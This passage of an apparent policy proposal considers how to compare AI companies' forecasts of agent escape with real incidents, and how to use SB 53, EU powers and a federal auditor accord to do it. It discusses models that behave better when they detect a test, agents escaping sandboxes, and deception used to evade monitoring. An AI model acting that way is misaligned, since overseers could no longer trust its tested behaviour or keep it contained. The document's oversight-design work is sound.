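A written forecast could become evidence against the company. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*), and the state then sued in November over the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI's executives had written in May that their agents had a 30% chance of escaping, that document would have been very useful to the state. Company lawyers may well advise staff not to write forecasts down, or to keep them vague.

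Storing the forecasts with an outside body would give limited protection, since a court can demand documents from that body too. But forecasts can also help a company defend itself. California's AI safety law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. A dated forecast that matches the company's public statements would help show that this exception applies. Legislators could also bar the use of such forecasts in lawsuits, although this would deprive victims of some of the best evidence of what a company knew. A compromise would protect honest forecasts unless the company concealed them from its board.

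The company also controls what outsiders see. For instance, the agreement for METR and Redwood's investigation excluded OpenAI's safeguards. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers in future investigations to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The proposed study also needs a full staff list, the original alert and incident logs, and records of agent-hours. The auditor, not the company, should choose which weeks of logs to inspect. The contract should let the auditor publish any refusal of access, and the fee should not depend on the findings.

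### Models that recognize a test

A model that behaves better when it detects a test will make the company's safeguards look stronger than they are. This can distort the results of both the planted episodes and the attack on the sandbox if models take part. Having people lead the attack helps, because they will try to escape even though they know it is a test.

For the other questions, the study should rely on ordinary work wherever possible and directly measure how testing changes behavior. Suppose agents break rules in two of 10,000 test tasks and in nine of 10,000 closely matched real ones. The tests then understate the rate by a factor of 4.5, and forecasts based on them need a similar correction. The correction would probably not transfer to very different tasks. The design could also miss a model that misbehaves only when it has a rare opportunity to do serious damage, because that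 opportunity might not arise in either sample.

### Rules that could supply the data

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in which they agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The auditor will assess whether a company's controls on its models are working and report to a committee of the company's board, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies also promised to have minimum standards for their technical controls by January 31, 2027. But the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

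These auditors would be well placed to run the study because they need access to the controls anyway. They would have to ask leaders to forecast the results before testing begins, since testing the controls does not by itself show whether leaders overrate them. Collecting the forecasts would add little to the cost.

The federal government may also start to collect data on outcomes. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government's AI task force plans a system through which companies would give early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, in October.

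Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had compulsory powers to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. An evaluation could show whether forecasts about a released model's behavior were right. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, so an evaluation might not cover the internal tests in which the Hugging Face attack began. The EU's code of practice, as quoted by METR, requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. A researcher could ask staff to forecast when a model will reach that tier.

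California's SB 53 comes closest to collecting both beliefs and outcomes. The law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). These summaries are dated records of what a company believed. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

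The law sets a high threshold for these incidents. Most of the definition requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and does not occur in a test designed to elicit it. The state said that the Hugging Face hack did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A level 3 incident in the proposed study can therefore fall below California's threshold.

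Outsiders will see little of what the state collects. The law exempts the incident reports and the risk assessments from public records requests. The first annual report on incidents is due on January 1, 2027, and will contain only anonymized totals, so nobody outside government could match an incident to the company that had assessed the risk.

The rules may soon become stricter. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In November, the state released its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, argues that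 California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

The most useful changes for measuring overconfidence would be to lower the threshold for incidents and require a numerical forecast in each quarterly summary. Developers would also have to report their agent-hours, which the law does not require in incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services could then compare each company's forecasts with its record, even if the office published only the ratios.
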